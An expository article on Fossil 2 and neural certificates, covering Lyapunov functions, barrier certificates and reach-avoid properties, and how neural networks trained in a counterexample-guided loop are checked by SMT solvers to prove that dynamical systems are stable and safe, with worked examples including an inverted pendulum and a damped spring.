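# Fossil 2 and neural certificates: proving that dynamical systems are safe and stable under few assumptions about the environment

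## How can one function prove something about every trajectory of a system?

A neural certificate is a small neural network that serves as a mathematical proof about a system that changes over time, such as a pendulum, a drone or a satellite. The network takes the system's current state and returns a single number. If those numbers obey certain inequalities throughout a region, the system is sure to settle down, stay out of danger or reach a goal, depending on the inequalities. Fossil 2 is a software tool from the University of Oxford and TU Delft that trains such networks and passes each one to an automated solver, which either confirms the inequalities or finds a state where they fail. *Fossil 2.0* (Edwards, Peruffo and Abate, 2023) presents it as the successor to a version that covered only stability and safety. The underlying proof technique is more than a century old and does not depend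 on neural networks.

### The system and its trajectories

A dynamical system is a state together with a fixed rule for how the state changes. For a pendulum of length l with a mass m on its end, the state is a pair of numbers: the angle x₁ from hanging straight down, and the angular velocity x₂. The angle alone will not do, since a pendulum that races through the bottom of its swing and one that hangs there at rest have the same angle and very different futures. With friction b at the pivot and gravity g, the rule is

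x₁' = x₂,  x₂' = −a sin x₁ − k x₂,

where the dash marks a rate of change, a = g/l and k = b/(ml²). This is a differential equation, x' = f(x) for short, and time in it runs continuously. Other systems move in steps, and a difference equation, x(t+1) = f(x(t)), gives the next state from the present one. Fossil 2 accepts both kinds.

A trajectory is the path of states the system follows from one starting state. An equilibrium is a state where f(x) = 0, so a system placed there stays there. The pendulum has one equilibrium where it hangs down and another where it balances upright, and only the lower one attracts nearby trajectories.

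Many systems also have an input. With a motor at the pivot, the rule becomes x' = f(x, u), where u is the torque. A feedback controller is a function that computes u from the current state. Once an engineer has fixed that function, the rate of change again depends only on x. The system and controller together are called the closed loop. Everything below about x' = f(x) therefore also applies to a controlled machine, as long as f includes the controller.

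Suppose we want to know whether the pendulum comes to rest from every starting state in some region. The direct approach is to solve the equations, but as Tedrake (2024) points out in *Underactuated Robotics*, even this simple system has no practical closed-form solution for the angle as a function of time. A computer can approximate one trajectory for a finite time, but the starting states form a continuum, so a million simulated runs still leave almost all of them untested. And if a run stays safe for an hour, we can only extrapolate to the second hour.

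One could instead divide the state space into finitely many cells and search the resulting graph exhaustively. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) reviews this approach, called formal abstraction. Its persistent problem is the number of cells. With 100 cells per dimension, a system with eight state variables needs 10¹⁶. A certificate avoids both solving for the trajectories and dividing the state space.

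### A function that only goes down

The total energy of the pendulum, scaled to be zero when it hangs at rest, is

V(x) = ½x₂² + a(1 − cos x₁).

How fast does V change as the pendulum moves? By the chain rule, one multiplies each partial derivative of V by the rate of change of the matching variable and adds up:

V' = (a sin x₁)·x₂ + x₂·(−a sin x₁ − k x₂) = −k x₂².

The result is never positive, so friction removes energy whenever the system is moving. The calculation used the equations and the function V, and did not require knowing any trajectory. The quantity it produced, the gradient of V multiplied by f, is the Lie derivative of V. It is a function of the state that gives the rate at which V would change if the system were passing through a given point. In discrete time, the change over one step, V(f(x)) − V(x), plays the same role. *C21 Nonlinear Systems* (Margellos, 2025) also describes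 the method's appeal as analysing stability without explicitly computing the solutions.

Aleksandr Lyapunov made a general method of it in his doctoral thesis of 1892, "The general problem of the stability of motion", which the Lund University slides *Lecture 4 — Lyapunov Stability* boil down to the thought that a system whose energy drains away must be stable. The function need not be a physical energy. Let x* be an equilibrium inside a region X. A smooth function V is a Lyapunov function if

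- V(x*) = 0,
- V(x) > 0 at every other state in X,
- the Lie derivative of V is below 0 at every other state in X.

These conditions guarantee convergence. If the level c is low enough, the states with V(x) ≤ c form a closed and bounded set inside X, called a sublevel set. A trajectory that starts in this set cannot leave it, because V would have to rise above c, and V only decreases along trajectories. V is also never negative, so it must approach some limit v along the trajectory. If v were greater than zero, the trajectory would always stay among states with V between v and c, a closed and bounded set that excludes the equilibrium. The Lie derivative has a negative maximum on this set, say −r. V would then fall by at least r per unit of time and become negative after more than c/r units, which contradicts the positivity condition. Hence v is zero, and since V is zero only at x*, the trajectory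 converges to x*.

The choice of c matters because the argument doesn't cover trajectories that start in X but outside the sublevel set, and these may leave X. Tedrake illustrates this with the one-dimensional system x' = −x + x³ and the function V = ½x². The Lie derivative is −x² + x⁴, which is negative for −1 < x < 1 except at x = 0. Every trajectory that starts in that interval converges to 0, so the interval belongs to the region of attraction of 0. There is another equilibrium at x = 1, and trajectories that start beyond it go to infinity. V gives the exact boundary in this example, but a certificate usually covers only part of the true region.

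Strictly speaking, the pendulum's energy fails the test. Its Lie derivative −k x₂² is zero whenever the pendulum is momentarily still, at the top of each swing for instance, and the conditions demand a negative number there. LaSalle's theorem, an extension of Lyapunov's, rescues the conclusion by observing that the pendulum cannot linger in such a state unless it is at an equilibrium. Another way out is to change the function. Göksu, in *MTM5101 Week8*, replaces the kinetic term ½x₂² by a general quadratic in both variables, and one choice that works is

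V(x) = ½x₂² + ½k x₁x₂ + ¼k²x₁² + a(1 − cos x₁),

with Lie derivative −½k x₂² − ½ak x₁ sin x₁. That is negative for all angles short of upright, except at rest at the bottom. No physicist would call this quantity energy, and it does the job better than energy does.

A Lyapunov function V only has to decrease along each trajectory, at any rate, whereas solving the equations requires one exact answer. Tedrake observes that where one such function exists, many nearby functions usually satisfy the same inequalities, so a computer has a chance of finding one by approximate search. Computer scientists use the same freedom when they prove that a program halts. Abate explains that they look for a ranking function, a positive quantity that decreases at every step of the program until it reaches its minimum.

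### A line that trajectories cannot cross

Stability is often not the worry. A drone that returns to its hovering point after first passing through a wall is stable. For safety one needs a different certificate, the barrier certificate, which involves a set of starting states and a set of unsafe states. Edwards, Peruffo and Abate (2023), in *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models*, the theoretical companion to the tool paper, define it as a smooth function B such that

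- B(x) ≤ 0 at every starting state,
- B(x) > 0 at every unsafe state,
- the Lie derivative of B is below 0 at every state where B(x) = 0.

Suppose a trajectory went from a starting state to an unsafe one. B changes continuously along it, from a value at or below 0 to a value above 0, so there is a last moment at which B equals 0, after which it stays positive until the trajectory reaches the unsafe state. B cannot be falling at that moment, since it is positive immediately afterwards. But the condition on the Lie derivative means that B is falling wherever it equals 0. This is a contradiction, so no trajectory from a starting state ever reaches an unsafe one. Edwards and colleagues make the same argument using a theorem that Mitio Nagumo published in 1942, by which a trajectory that starts inside a set never leaves it if the dynamics point inwards all along the set's border.

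The system x' = −x, whose state decays towards 0, is simple enough to check by hand. The starting states are those with |x| ≤ ½, the unsafe states are those with 2 ≤ |x| ≤ 3, and the candidate is B(x) = x² − 1. B is at most −¾ on the starting states and at least 3 on the unsafe states. Its Lie derivative is 2x·(−x) = −2x², which is −2 at x = 1 and x = −1, the only points where B equals 0. All the conditions hold, so no trajectory from the starting set ever becomes unsafe. For the reversed dynamics x' = x, the Lie derivative at those two points is +2, so the candidate fails. The reversed system is in fact unsafe, because the state grows without limit from any start other than 0.

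Fossil 2's version of the barrier constrains the Lie derivative only on the surface where B = 0. Other versions constrain it throughout the state space. In Tedrake's notes, B may not increase anywhere, and in *Safe Control with Learned Certificates*, a survey of the field by Dawson, Gao and Fan (2022), the permitted rate of change depends on the value of B. Fossil 2's looser condition gives the search more functions to choose from.

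### Sound and complete

A proof method is sound if it never accepts a false claim, and complete if it finds a proof whenever the claim is true. Edwards and colleagues describe Fossil 2 as sound but not complete. They stress that one can conclude nothing when it returns no certificate, but if it does return one, the property holds for the equations in question.

The gap has more than one cause. One is that the candidate may be the wrong one. For x' = −x + x³ with the starting and unsafe sets of the last example, the candidate B(x) = x² − 2.25 fails because its Lie derivative is positive, about 5.6, on its zero surface at x = 1.5 and x = −1.5. Yet every trajectory from the starting set converges to 0 and is safe, and x² − ¼ proves the safety.

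Some safe systems have no barrier certificate of this form. Under the rule x' = 0 nothing moves, so no trajectory that starts safe can become unsafe. But any continuous B that is at most 0 at the starting states and positive at the unsafe ones must equal 0 somewhere in between, and its Lie derivative there is 0, when the certificate requires it to be below 0. Edwards and colleagues therefore overstate slightly when they write that barriers of this form exist for any safe system. The system has to be safe with some margin, so that it stays safe if the dynamics change slightly. This restriction matters little in engineering, since few people would want to rely on a machine with no safety margin.

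### What the solver does

We can quickly check x² − 1 at two points by hand, but checking a network with several layers on a system with three or more state variables requires a computer. Training evaluates the conditions at many sample points, which doesn't prove that they hold everywhere, because a network can satisfy every condition at every sampled point and violate one between them. Dawson and colleagues note that even a training error of zero is only statistical evidence that a certificate is valid.

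The instrument that closes the gaps is an SMT solver (the letters stand for "satisfiability modulo theories"). Its simpler ancestor, the SAT solver, takes a formula built from true-or-false variables and decides whether any assignment makes the whole formula true. Given "p or q, and not both p and r", it might return p true, q true, r false. An SMT solver does the same for formulas that contain richer objects, such as inequalities between real numbers. Edwards and colleagues offer this example:

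g(x) = tanh(2 − 2x) − 3 tanh(1 − x) + 3/2.

A plot suggests that g is never negative for x ≥ 0, since its value at 0 is about 0.18 and the curve rises from there. The solver proves this by returning "unsatisfiable", which means that no real number x ≥ 0 has g(x) < 0. It can cover infinitely many numbers because it works with whole ranges of values, or with the algebra of the formula, instead of checking points one at a time. The function g is a tiny neural network with two neurons, so this is already a proof about a network.

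A certificate condition is a statement about all states: at every x in this set, that inequality holds. SMT solvers are built to answer a question of the opposite shape, whether some x exists that makes a formula true. The bridge between the two is negation. "Every state satisfies the condition" is the same claim as "no state violates it", so one writes down the violation and asks the solver for an example. For the barrier x² − 1 under x' = −x, the formula reads:

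(|x| ≤ ½ and x² − 1 > 0), or (2 ≤ |x| ≤ 3 and x² − 1 ≤ 0), or (x² − 1 = 0 and −2x² ≥ 0).

The solver finds that no real number satisfies any of the three brackets, which completes the proof. If the system were x' = x, the last bracket would contain 2x² ≥ 0 instead, and the solver would return x = 1 or x = −1 as a counterexample. Fossil 2 adds such points to the training data and trains again.

The method's soundness therefore depends on the solver never returning "unsatisfiable" when a violating state exists. False counterexamples do less harm. dReal, one of the solvers Fossil 2 can call, works with a small numerical tolerance and may report a state that only nearly violates the conditions. Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020) note in *Neural Lyapunov Control* that such false alarms add training points but do not affect the correctness of an accepted certificate. They class the underlying problem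 as NP-hard, which in practice means that computing time can grow explosively with the size of the formula.

### Where the function comes from

For most of the method's history, people found Lyapunov functions by hand, using physical intuition and a lot of luck. To automate the search, one chooses a template, which is a family of functions with adjustable coefficients, and a computer looks for coefficients that work. For stable linear systems, a quadratic template always works, and standard software can compute the coefficients. For nonlinear systems, the usual template has been polynomials of a fixed degree.

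A template can be too poor for the job, and it does not take an exotic system to show it. The first worked example in the Fossil 2 tool paper is

x' = y − x³,  y' = −x,

which is stable around the origin: x² + y² has Lie derivative −2x⁴, and LaSalle's theorem supplies the rest. The sample configuration sets the template to quadratic functions. Now take any quadratic V = px² + qxy + ry². Where x = 0 its Lie derivative is qy², so q has to be negative. Where y = 0 the Lie derivative is −qx² − 2px⁴, and with q negative that is positive close to the origin. So no quadratic satisfies the strict conditions, and a sound solver given those conditions in full has to reject every candidate the template can offer. One extra term is enough to fix it. The function x² + y² − ½xy³ passes all the conditions on the disc of radius 1.

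Raising the degree of the polynomials helps in a case like this, but not always. Chang and colleagues cite theoretical results showing that some very simple systems are stable from every starting state but have no polynomial Lyapunov function of any degree. Neural networks are attractive as templates because they can represent functions of many shapes. A network of the kind Fossil 2 uses multiplies the state by a table of weights and applies a fixed curve, such as tanh, to each result. It may repeat these steps with another table before taking a weighted sum of the results. If the fixed curve is squaring, one layer gives the classical quadratics, while tanh gives functions that no polynomial matches exactly. For continuous-time systems, the curve has to be smooth because the Lie derivative needs a gradient.

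The standard argument for networks is that a large enough one can approximate any continuous function, but Dawson and colleagues concede that polynomials can too. They argue for networks on the basis of size instead. With n state variables, the number of terms in a polynomial of degree d grows like n to the power d, while the input layer of a network with d neurons has about n times d weights. The comparison is loose, because neuron count and polynomial degree measure different things, and a network with few weights can still be hard to verify. The better reason may be the practical one that gradient descent, the usual procedure for training networks, copes well with many weights at once. Because the Lyapunov and barrier conditions have slack, it does not have to find an exact answer.

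Dawson and colleagues trace the idea of learning a certificate to a 1994 paper by Prokhorov; *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024) also cites a theoretical discussion by Long and Bayoumi from 1993. In 2005 Serpen framed the search as minimising an error over sample points, which is essentially how it works today, but he didn't demonstrate a learned certificate. Petridis and Petridis trained one with a genetic algorithm in 2006. In 2008 Noroozi and colleagues learned approximate Lyapunov functions for systems with two and three state variables, but little work followed for about a decade.

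The idea of training a neural network as a Lyapunov function came back in 2018 with *The Lyapunov Neural Network*. Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause trained a network to fit the largest safe region of a system with a given controller, and tested it on a simulated pendulum. They checked a relaxed form of the conditions at sampled points. In 2019, Chang and colleagues trained the controller and the Lyapunov function together and used the solver dReal to search for violations over the whole region, so an accepted certificate was a proof. Around the same time, Abate, Peruffo and their co-workers were also building solver-checked Lyapunov functions and barriers. They merged that work into the first Fossil in 2021. Fossil 2 followed in 2023, adding controllers, discrete time and more properties.

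## Which properties can Fossil 2 certify?

Fossil 2 can certify seven properties, including stability and safety. The other five build on these two and sound similar, but one of them still holds if a machine crashes after reaching its goal.

All seven are claims about how trajectories relate to certain sets of states, most of which the user specifies. Edwards and colleagues work with four:

- the initial set I, where trajectories start,
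- the unsafe set U, which they have to avoid,
- the goal set G, which they have to enter,
- the final set F, where they have to stay once they have reached the goal.

G lies inside F, and F does not overlap U. For a delivery drone, U might be the buildings, G a small region above the landing pad, and F a slightly larger region where the drone may drift while hovering. Some properties use a safe set S instead of U, and then everything outside S is unsafe.

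One pattern covers the whole list. Abate, in *Sound Verification and Synthesis with Logic and Data*, a set of lecture slides, writes it for systems that move in steps, and it reads the same in continuous time: for every starting state in I there is a time T such that

x(t) is outside U for t < T,  x(T) is in G,  x(t) is in F for t ≥ T.

If F is the whole state space, trajectories may do anything after T. If G and F are both "everywhere outside U", the only remaining requirement is safety. If G and F contain only an equilibrium x*, the trajectory has to converge to x*, and T may be infinite because a trajectory normally approaches an equilibrium without reaching it. For example, under x' = −x, the state halves every 0.69 units of time and never reaches 0.

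### Convergence from a region chosen in advance

Edwards and colleagues call a system stable if there is some initial set I, more than a single point or a thin line, from which every trajectory converges to x*. For the region-of-attraction property, the user supplies I, and every trajectory from that set must converge to x*.

The size and shape of the region where a certificate proves convergence depend on the template, as Edwards (2024) points out in his Oxford thesis, *Formal Verification of Dynamical Models via Neural Synthesis*, and the user sees them only once the certificate has been found. For example, x² + y² and x² + 9y² are both Lyapunov functions for the system x' = −x, y' = −y on the disc of radius 1, but each proves convergence only from a sublevel set inside the disc. For x² + y², the largest such set is the whole disc. For x² + 9y², it is an ellipse three times as wide as it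 is tall, which fills a third of the disc. The second function is a valid proof of stability, but it doesn't show that the system recovers from the state (0, ½), which lies outside the ellipse.

A region-of-attraction certificate is a function V together with a level β such that

- V(x) ≤ β at every state in I,
- the sublevel set where V(x) ≤ β lies inside the region X under study,
- the Lyapunov conditions hold throughout that sublevel set.

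The middle condition, that the sublevel set must fit inside X, is easy to overlook because Edwards and colleagues state it only in the text around the formal definition. The definition itself includes only the states of the sublevel set that belong to X. Without this condition, a large enough β would always succeed. For example, every state of the disc satisfies x² + 9y² ≤ 9, but the ellipse defined by that inequality extends to three times the disc's radius, and the solver has checked nothing outside the disc. Fossil 2 estimates β from sample points in I, and the solver then checks that the sublevel set contains I. The initial set may have an awkward shape, and in one published test it consists of separate pieces.

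### Converging without touching the unsafe set

"Stable while avoid" combines the two basic properties, requiring every trajectory from I to converge to x* and never enter U. The certificate consists of a region-of-attraction function V and a barrier B for the same initial set, with no conditions beyond the usual ones for each function.

An example shows why the proof uses two functions. In the system x' = −x, y' = −y, every trajectory moves straight toward the origin. Let I be the disc of radius 0.2 around (1, 0), and U the disc of radius 0.2 around (0, 0.6). The function V = x² + y² with β = 1.44 proves convergence from I, but it cannot prove safety because its sublevel set contains all of U. The barrier B = y − 0.25 proves safety but not convergence. It is at most −0.05 on I and at least 0.15 on U, and its Lie derivative on the line B = 0 is −y = −0.25.

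The single function x² + 16y² could serve as both certificates here. It is a Lyapunov function, and it is below 1.71 on I and at least 2.56 on U, so its sublevel set at level 2 contains I and is disjoint from U. Control theorists call such a function a Lyapunov-barrier certificate. Edwards and colleagues preferred the pair because they found it easier to train two functions with fewer conditions on each.

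### Reaching a goal, with nothing promised afterwards

Many tasks don't call for convergence to a point. It is enough that the machine gets to some region in finite time and stays out of trouble on the way. "Reach while avoid" states this: for every start in I there is a finite T such that x(t) is in the safe set S from time 0 up to and including T, and x(T) is in G. The certificate is one function V, with a constant γ > 0, such that

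- V(x) ≤ 0 at every state in I,
- V(x) > 0 at every state on the border of S,
- the Lie derivative of V is at most −γ at every state in S where V(x) ≤ 0, except for states in G.

The proof resembles the ones for Lyapunov functions and barriers. V starts at or below 0 and falls until the trajectory enters the goal. The trajectory cannot reach the border of S first, because V is positive there. Since S is closed and bounded, V has a minimum on S and cannot keep falling at rate γ forever, so the trajectory must enter the goal in finite time.

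The constant γ rules out trajectories that approach the goal without ever reaching it. For the system x' = 1 − x, with the goal |x| ≤ 1 and V = x² − 4, the Lie derivative 2x(1 − x) is negative everywhere outside the goal. But a trajectory from x = 1.5 approaches 1 forever without reaching it, and the Lie derivative shrinks to 0 along the trajectory, so no γ works. The value of γ is unimportant because multiplying V by ten also multiplies the Lie derivative by ten, so the user can fix γ before training.

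Edwards and colleagues took the proof from Verdier and Mazo's *Formal controller synthesis for hybrid systems using genetic programming* (2020). Verdier and Mazo generated controllers and Lyapunov-like functions by a process modelled on evolution, then checked them with an SMT solver. Their method also covers systems that switch abruptly between different rules of motion.

A cart without brakes rolls to the right at constant speed, x' = 1, on a platform that stretches from 0 to 6. It starts somewhere between 1 and 2, and its goal is the stretch from 2.5 to 5. The function V(x) = (x − 3)² − 4 is a valid certificate with γ = 1. It is at most 0 on the initial set and equals 5 at both ends of the platform. Its Lie derivative, 2(x − 3), is below −1 at all the states where the condition on it applies, which are those with 1 ≤ x < 2.5. The cart does reach its goal, but it then keeps rolling and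 leaves the platform at x = 6.

The proof is correct. The condition on the Lie derivative does not apply inside G, so V may rise again there, and in this example it rises from −4 at x = 3 to 0 at x = 5. Edwards and colleagues warn that a trajectory may leave the goal set and then become unsafe. That may be acceptable for a missile interceptor or a sensor that needs a single reading. Anyone who takes "reaches the goal while avoiding obstacles" to be a lasting guarantee needs one of the next two properties.

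### Reaching a goal and staying

"Reach and stay while avoid" adds the final set F. Formally, there is some goal set G inside F such that every trajectory from I stays in S until a finite time T, is in G at time T, and is in F at all times from T on. The user specifies I, S and F but not G. The certificate is again a single function, with a second constant β < 0. V is at most 0 on I and positive on the border of S, as before, and

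- the Lie derivative of V is at most −γ at every state in S where V(x) ≤ 0, except for states in F,
- V(x) > β at every state on the border of F,
- the Lie derivative of V is at most −γ at every state in F where V(x) ≥ β.

Together these conditions ensure that the trajectory eventually stays inside F. V keeps falling until it reaches β, which can only happen inside F. After that, the trajectory cannot leave F. V is above β on the border of F, so V would first have to rise past β, but it falls whenever it equals β. The states in F with V(x) ≤ β therefore serve as the goal set.

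For the earlier system x' = −x, suppose I is |x| ≤ 2, S is |x| ≤ 3 and F is |x| ≤ 1. The function V = x² − 5 meets all the conditions with β = −4.5 and γ = 1, and the trap is the interval |x| ≤ 0.71 (about). With β = −4.75 and γ = ½, the same V gives a smaller trap, |x| ≤ 0.5. Fossil 2 looks for β only after the solver has confirmed the conditions that don't involve β. If it finds no suitable value, training continues.

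The property only concerns what happens from time T on, so a trajectory may enter F, leave it and come back before it stays there for good.

"Reach-avoid-remain" has the same formal statement without the words "there is some goal set", because the user specifies G as well as F. Edwards and colleagues introduced the certificate for this property, which consists of a reach-while-avoid function V for G and a barrier certificate B with G as its initial set and the border of F as its unsafe set. So B is at most 0 on G, positive on the border of F, and falling wherever it equals 0. V proves that the trajectory reaches G, and B proves that it stays in F afterwards.

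The trajectory may leave G again, but it stays in the set where B(x) ≤ 0, whose edge lies somewhere between G and the border of F. The user can therefore draw the goal in a convenient shape. For example, a trajectory that spirals inwards can enter a square goal at a corner, leave it through a side and enter it again, but it might still stay inside a circle drawn around the square.

Both properties also solve the cart's problem. F does not overlap the unsafe states, so a trajectory that stays in F after T remains safe.

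### Arrive, avoid, remain

Edwards and colleagues sort the seven properties with three labels. "Arrive" means trajectories reach a goal set or an equilibrium, "avoid" means they keep out of the unsafe set, and "remain" means they stay where they should after arriving. An equilibrium counts for both "arrive" and "remain".

| Property | Sets the user supplies | Arrive | Avoid | Remain | Functions |
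|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | none | yes | no | yes | 1 |
| Region of attraction | I | yes | no | yes | 1 |
| Safety | I, U | no | yes | no | 1 |
| Stable while avoid | I, U | yes | yes | yes | 2 |
| Reach while avoid | I, S, G | yes | yes | no | 1 |
| Reach and stay while avoid | I, S, F | yes | yes | yes | 1 |
| Reach-avoid-remain | I, S, G, F | yes | yes | yes | 2 |

The labels do not distinguish all the properties. Three rows have all three labels, but they differ in whether the system arrives in finite time and in who chooses the goal.

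In discrete time, Fossil 2 offers only Lyapunov functions and barrier certificates, so it can certify only stability and safety. Edwards and colleagues note that the other properties are just as meaningful in discrete time, but that the certificates do not carry over directly. For example, the continuous-time barrier condition on the Lie derivative applies only where B = 0, and a discrete-time system can jump across that surface. Under x(t+1) = 3x(t), the state goes from 0.5 to 1.5, and B = x² − 1 goes from −0.75 to 1.25 without ever being 0. A discrete-time barrier therefore has to constrain the next step from every state where B ≤ 0.

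The list leaves out some useful properties. One is convergence to a limit cycle, a closed loop that a system traces repeatedly, as a beating heart does. LaSalle's theorem provides a suitable kind of certificate, but Edwards and colleagues judge it impractical to search for one automatically unless the user already knows where the cycle lies. They also leave out sequences of goals, such as "visit A, then B, then C". Their latest paper on the tool explains that users can add their own certificates by coding an error measure for training the network and a formula that describes a violation for the solver.

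### The inverted pendulum

The tool paper's case study uses reach-avoid-remain, the property with the most sets to specify. The system is a pendulum that has to balance upright. Edwards and colleagues give it a mass of 0.15, a length of 0.5, friction 0.1 and gravity 9.81. With x₁ as the angle from upright and x₂ as the angular velocity, the equations come to

x₁' = x₂ + u₁,  x₂' = 19.62 sin x₁ − 2.67 x₂ + u₂.

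The sine now has a plus sign, unlike in the hanging pendulum, because gravity pulls the mass away from the upright position. The input u₂ acts like a motor at the pivot. The input u₁ is unusual because it changes the angle directly, which no motor does.

The user describes the task with five square boxes centred on the upright position. Each bound applies to both the angle, in radians, and the angular velocity:

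- the domain, in which Fossil 2 works: 3.5,
- the safe set S: 3,
- the initial set I: 2,
- the final set F: 0.2,
- the goal set G: 0.1.

An angle of 2 radians is about 115 degrees, so the pendulum may start well below the horizontal. It must come within 6 degrees of upright and then stay within 12 degrees.

Fossil 2 trained three networks together. Two are the certificate functions V and B. For each, the configuration lists six neurons and two activation functions, a sigmoid (an S-shaped curve) and squaring. The third is the controller, which has a hidden layer of eight neurons. Its activations are all linear, so each control input is a weighted sum of the angle and the velocity. The solver was dReal, which can handle the sine, unlike solvers limited to polynomials. After 50 seconds, Fossil 2 returned a controller and a certificate that dReal had accepted. Under that controller, every trajectory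 of the equations that starts in I reaches G without leaving S and then never leaves F. The certificate does not prove that the pendulum comes to rest exactly upright, which the task did not require.

Edwards and colleagues call the task relatively simple, and one can in fact solve it by hand. Choose the controller u₁ = −20x₁ − x₂ and u₂ = −20x₂, and let both functions be circles:

V = x₁² + x₂² − 8.5,  B = x₁² + x₂² − 0.03.

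The corners of I have x₁² + x₂² = 8, and the nearest points on the border of S have 9, so the circle V = 0 passes between the two boxes. In the same way, the circle B = 0 passes between the corners of G, at 0.02, and the border of F, at 0.04. V and B differ only by a constant, so they have the same Lie derivative,

−40x₁² + 39.24 x₂ sin x₁ − 45.33x₂².

The sine of an angle is never larger in size than the angle, and 2|x₁x₂| is never more than x₁² + x₂², so the whole expression is at most −20(x₁² + x₂²). All the conditions hold because this is below −0.2 outside G, which gives γ = 0.2 for V, and at most −0.6 on the circle B = 0.

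The solution by hand depends on the unusual input u₁. If a motor at the pivot were the only input, the Lie derivative of V would be 2x₂(x₁ + x₂'), which is 0 whenever the pendulum is momentarily still, whatever the motor does. A function with circular level sets would then fail, and we would have to look for one with a different shape.

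## How does Fossil 2 find a certificate and check it?

Fossil 2's cycle of training, checking and retraining is an example of counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS), a method that computer scientists first used to write programs automatically. The cycle ends when the solver proves that no failing state exists or when the tool runs out of attempts.

The task is to find network weights for which the certificate conditions hold at every state. Edwards and colleagues call this an exists-forall query, since its logical form is "there are weights such that, for all states, ...". Finding the weights and checking every state are hard to do together, so CEGIS gives each job to software that is good at it. The learner, which is ordinary neural-network training, looks for weights that work on a finite list of sample states. The verifier, an SMT solver, then checks those weights at every state.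 Only the verifier's answer counts as a proof, so a mistake by the learner wastes time but does no other harm.

As Abate describes the method, training uses samples of the dynamics, so a program that returns f(x) for a given x is enough. The solver that checks the certificate, however, needs the equations for f.

Two smaller components connect the learner and the verifier. The translator turns the trained network into a formula for the solver, and the consolidator turns the solver's counterexample into a batch of new training points.

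### One run by hand

Take a mass on a spring, with friction. If x is its position and y its velocity, suitable units give

x' = y,  y' = −x − y.

The task is to find a Lyapunov function on the disc of radius 1 around the origin. As a template we use a network with two neurons that square their inputs. To keep the arithmetic short, only two of its weights, a and w, will vary:

V(x, y) = a·x² + (w·x + y)².

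Fossil 2 begins by drawing random states from the disc, say 1000 of them. It simulates no trajectories, because the conditions on V and its Lie derivative V' concern one state at a time. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, which is a number that measures how badly the conditions fail on the sample. Edwards and colleagues give a simple version:

L = average of max(0, −V) + average of max(0, V').

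A sample state adds to L only if V is negative there or V' is positive. L doesn't need to include the condition V(0, 0) = 0, because the network has no constant terms and so returns 0 at the origin whatever its weights are.

Suppose training stops at a = 1 and w = 0. The candidate is then V = x² + y², with V' = 2xy + 2y(−x − y) = −2y². This is negative unless y is exactly 0, which practically never happens in a random sample. The loss is therefore 0 on all 1000 states, so further training would not change the candidate.

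The translator writes out V and V' as formulas, and the solver checks whether any state in the disc, apart from the origin, has V ≤ 0 or V' ≥ 0. Many states do, such as (0.5, 0), where V' is 0 because the mass is momentarily still at the end of its swing. The solver returns one of these states, and the candidate fails.

One extra point among 1000 barely changes an average, so the consolidator adds more. It picks random points around the counterexample, since nearby states are likely to fail too. It also follows the gradient from the counterexample towards states where the violation is worse. Our candidate has no such states, because its V' is −2y², which is never above 0. The candidate x² − ½xy + y² would have some, since its V' rises from 0.125 at (0.5, 0) to about 0.52 at the edge of the disc.

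Training now resumes on the larger sample. At the counterexample, V' is −w/2, so any increase in w repairs the failure. But gradient descent on the simple loss doesn't raise w, because max(0, V') is already 0 when V' is 0. Fossil 2 supports other penalties that avoid this problem, such as softplus, log(1 + e^z), a smooth curve that slopes upwards everywhere. With softplus, gradient descent raises w and keeps raising it after V' becomes negative.

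Suppose it arrives at a = 1.25 and w = 0.5. Then

V = 1.25x² + (0.5x + y)² = 1.5x² + xy + y²,

V' = (3x + y)·y + (x + 2y)(−x − y) = −(x² + y²).

At the old counterexample, V' is now −0.25. V is a sum of two squares with positive weights, so it is 0 only where x = 0 and 0.5x + y = 0, which is the origin. V' is also 0 only at the origin. The solver returns "unsatisfiable", and the run ends with a proof of stability.

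In practice, training produces coefficients like 0.4987, and the translator rounds them to a chosen precision before the check. Edwards and colleagues added this step because awkward coefficients, such as those around 10⁻⁸, slow the solver down. Rounding can make a valid candidate invalid. For the spring, x² + c·xy + y² is a valid Lyapunov function whenever c lies strictly between 0 and 1.6. So c = 10⁻⁸ is valid, but rounding it to three decimals gives x² + y², which has just failed. Fossil 2 then needs another round of training. Rounding cannot lead to a false proof, because the solver checks the rounded function.

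Nothing guarantees that the loop ends, so Fossil 2 limits the number of rounds, by default to 10. In their experiments, Edwards and colleagues allowed 25 rounds, or 100 for "stable while avoid" and "reach-avoid-remain", which need two functions. Some problems that look hard take very few rounds. *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Functions and Barrier Certificates*, a poster on the first Fossil by Edwards, Abate and colleagues, shows a barrier for starting and unsafe sets of irregular shape. The barrier is a network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons, and the tool found it in two rounds and 60 seconds.

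Edwards and colleagues describe the output as a yes or a no in their latest paper. The architecture diagram in their 2024 conference paper labels the negative outcome "Unknown", which is more accurate because the method is sound but not complete.

An earlier method for neural barriers did not use this feedback. It trained on a large sample, checked the result at the end, and started again from scratch on the same data if the check failed. Peruffo, Ahmed and Abate (2020), in *Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models*, report that their loop was up to a hundred times faster and needed up to a thousand times less data. Not all of the improvement is due to the loop, because they also used polynomial networks, whose formulas are easier to check.

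### The loss for a barrier

A barrier certificate has conditions on three different sets, so Fossil 2 draws a separate sample for each and adds up three penalties:

L = (1/N_I) Σ m(B(d)), over the N_I sampled starting states,

 + (1/N_U) Σ m(−B(d)), over the N_U sampled unsafe states,

 + (1/N) Σ m(B'(d)), over those of the N samples from the whole state space where |B(d)| ≤ ε.

Here d is a sample state and m is an increasing function such as softplus. Each line corresponds to one barrier condition, and the minus sign appears because B must be positive at the unsafe states.

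A random sample practically never contains a state where B is exactly 0, so for the last condition training uses a thin band of states where B is within ε of 0. For B = x² − 1 and 1000 samples spread evenly between −3 and 3, a band with ε = 0.1 contains about 33 of them. In the proof, the solver checks the condition on B = 0 itself, not on the band.

Training can also reduce the last penalty without improving the barrier, by making the function so steep that few samples fall in the band. For example, 100(x² − 1) has the same zeros as x² − 1, but its band contains only a third of a sample on average. Under the dynamics x' = x, its Lie derivative at the zeros is +200, when it should be negative. The penalty is still 0 most of the time, because the band usually contains no samples.

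Peruffo and colleagues found that training kept producing candidates with an empty band, whatever width they chose. They therefore changed the last term so that a point in the band lowers the loss if B is falling there and adds nothing to it if B is rising. With this change, an empty band is no longer an advantage.

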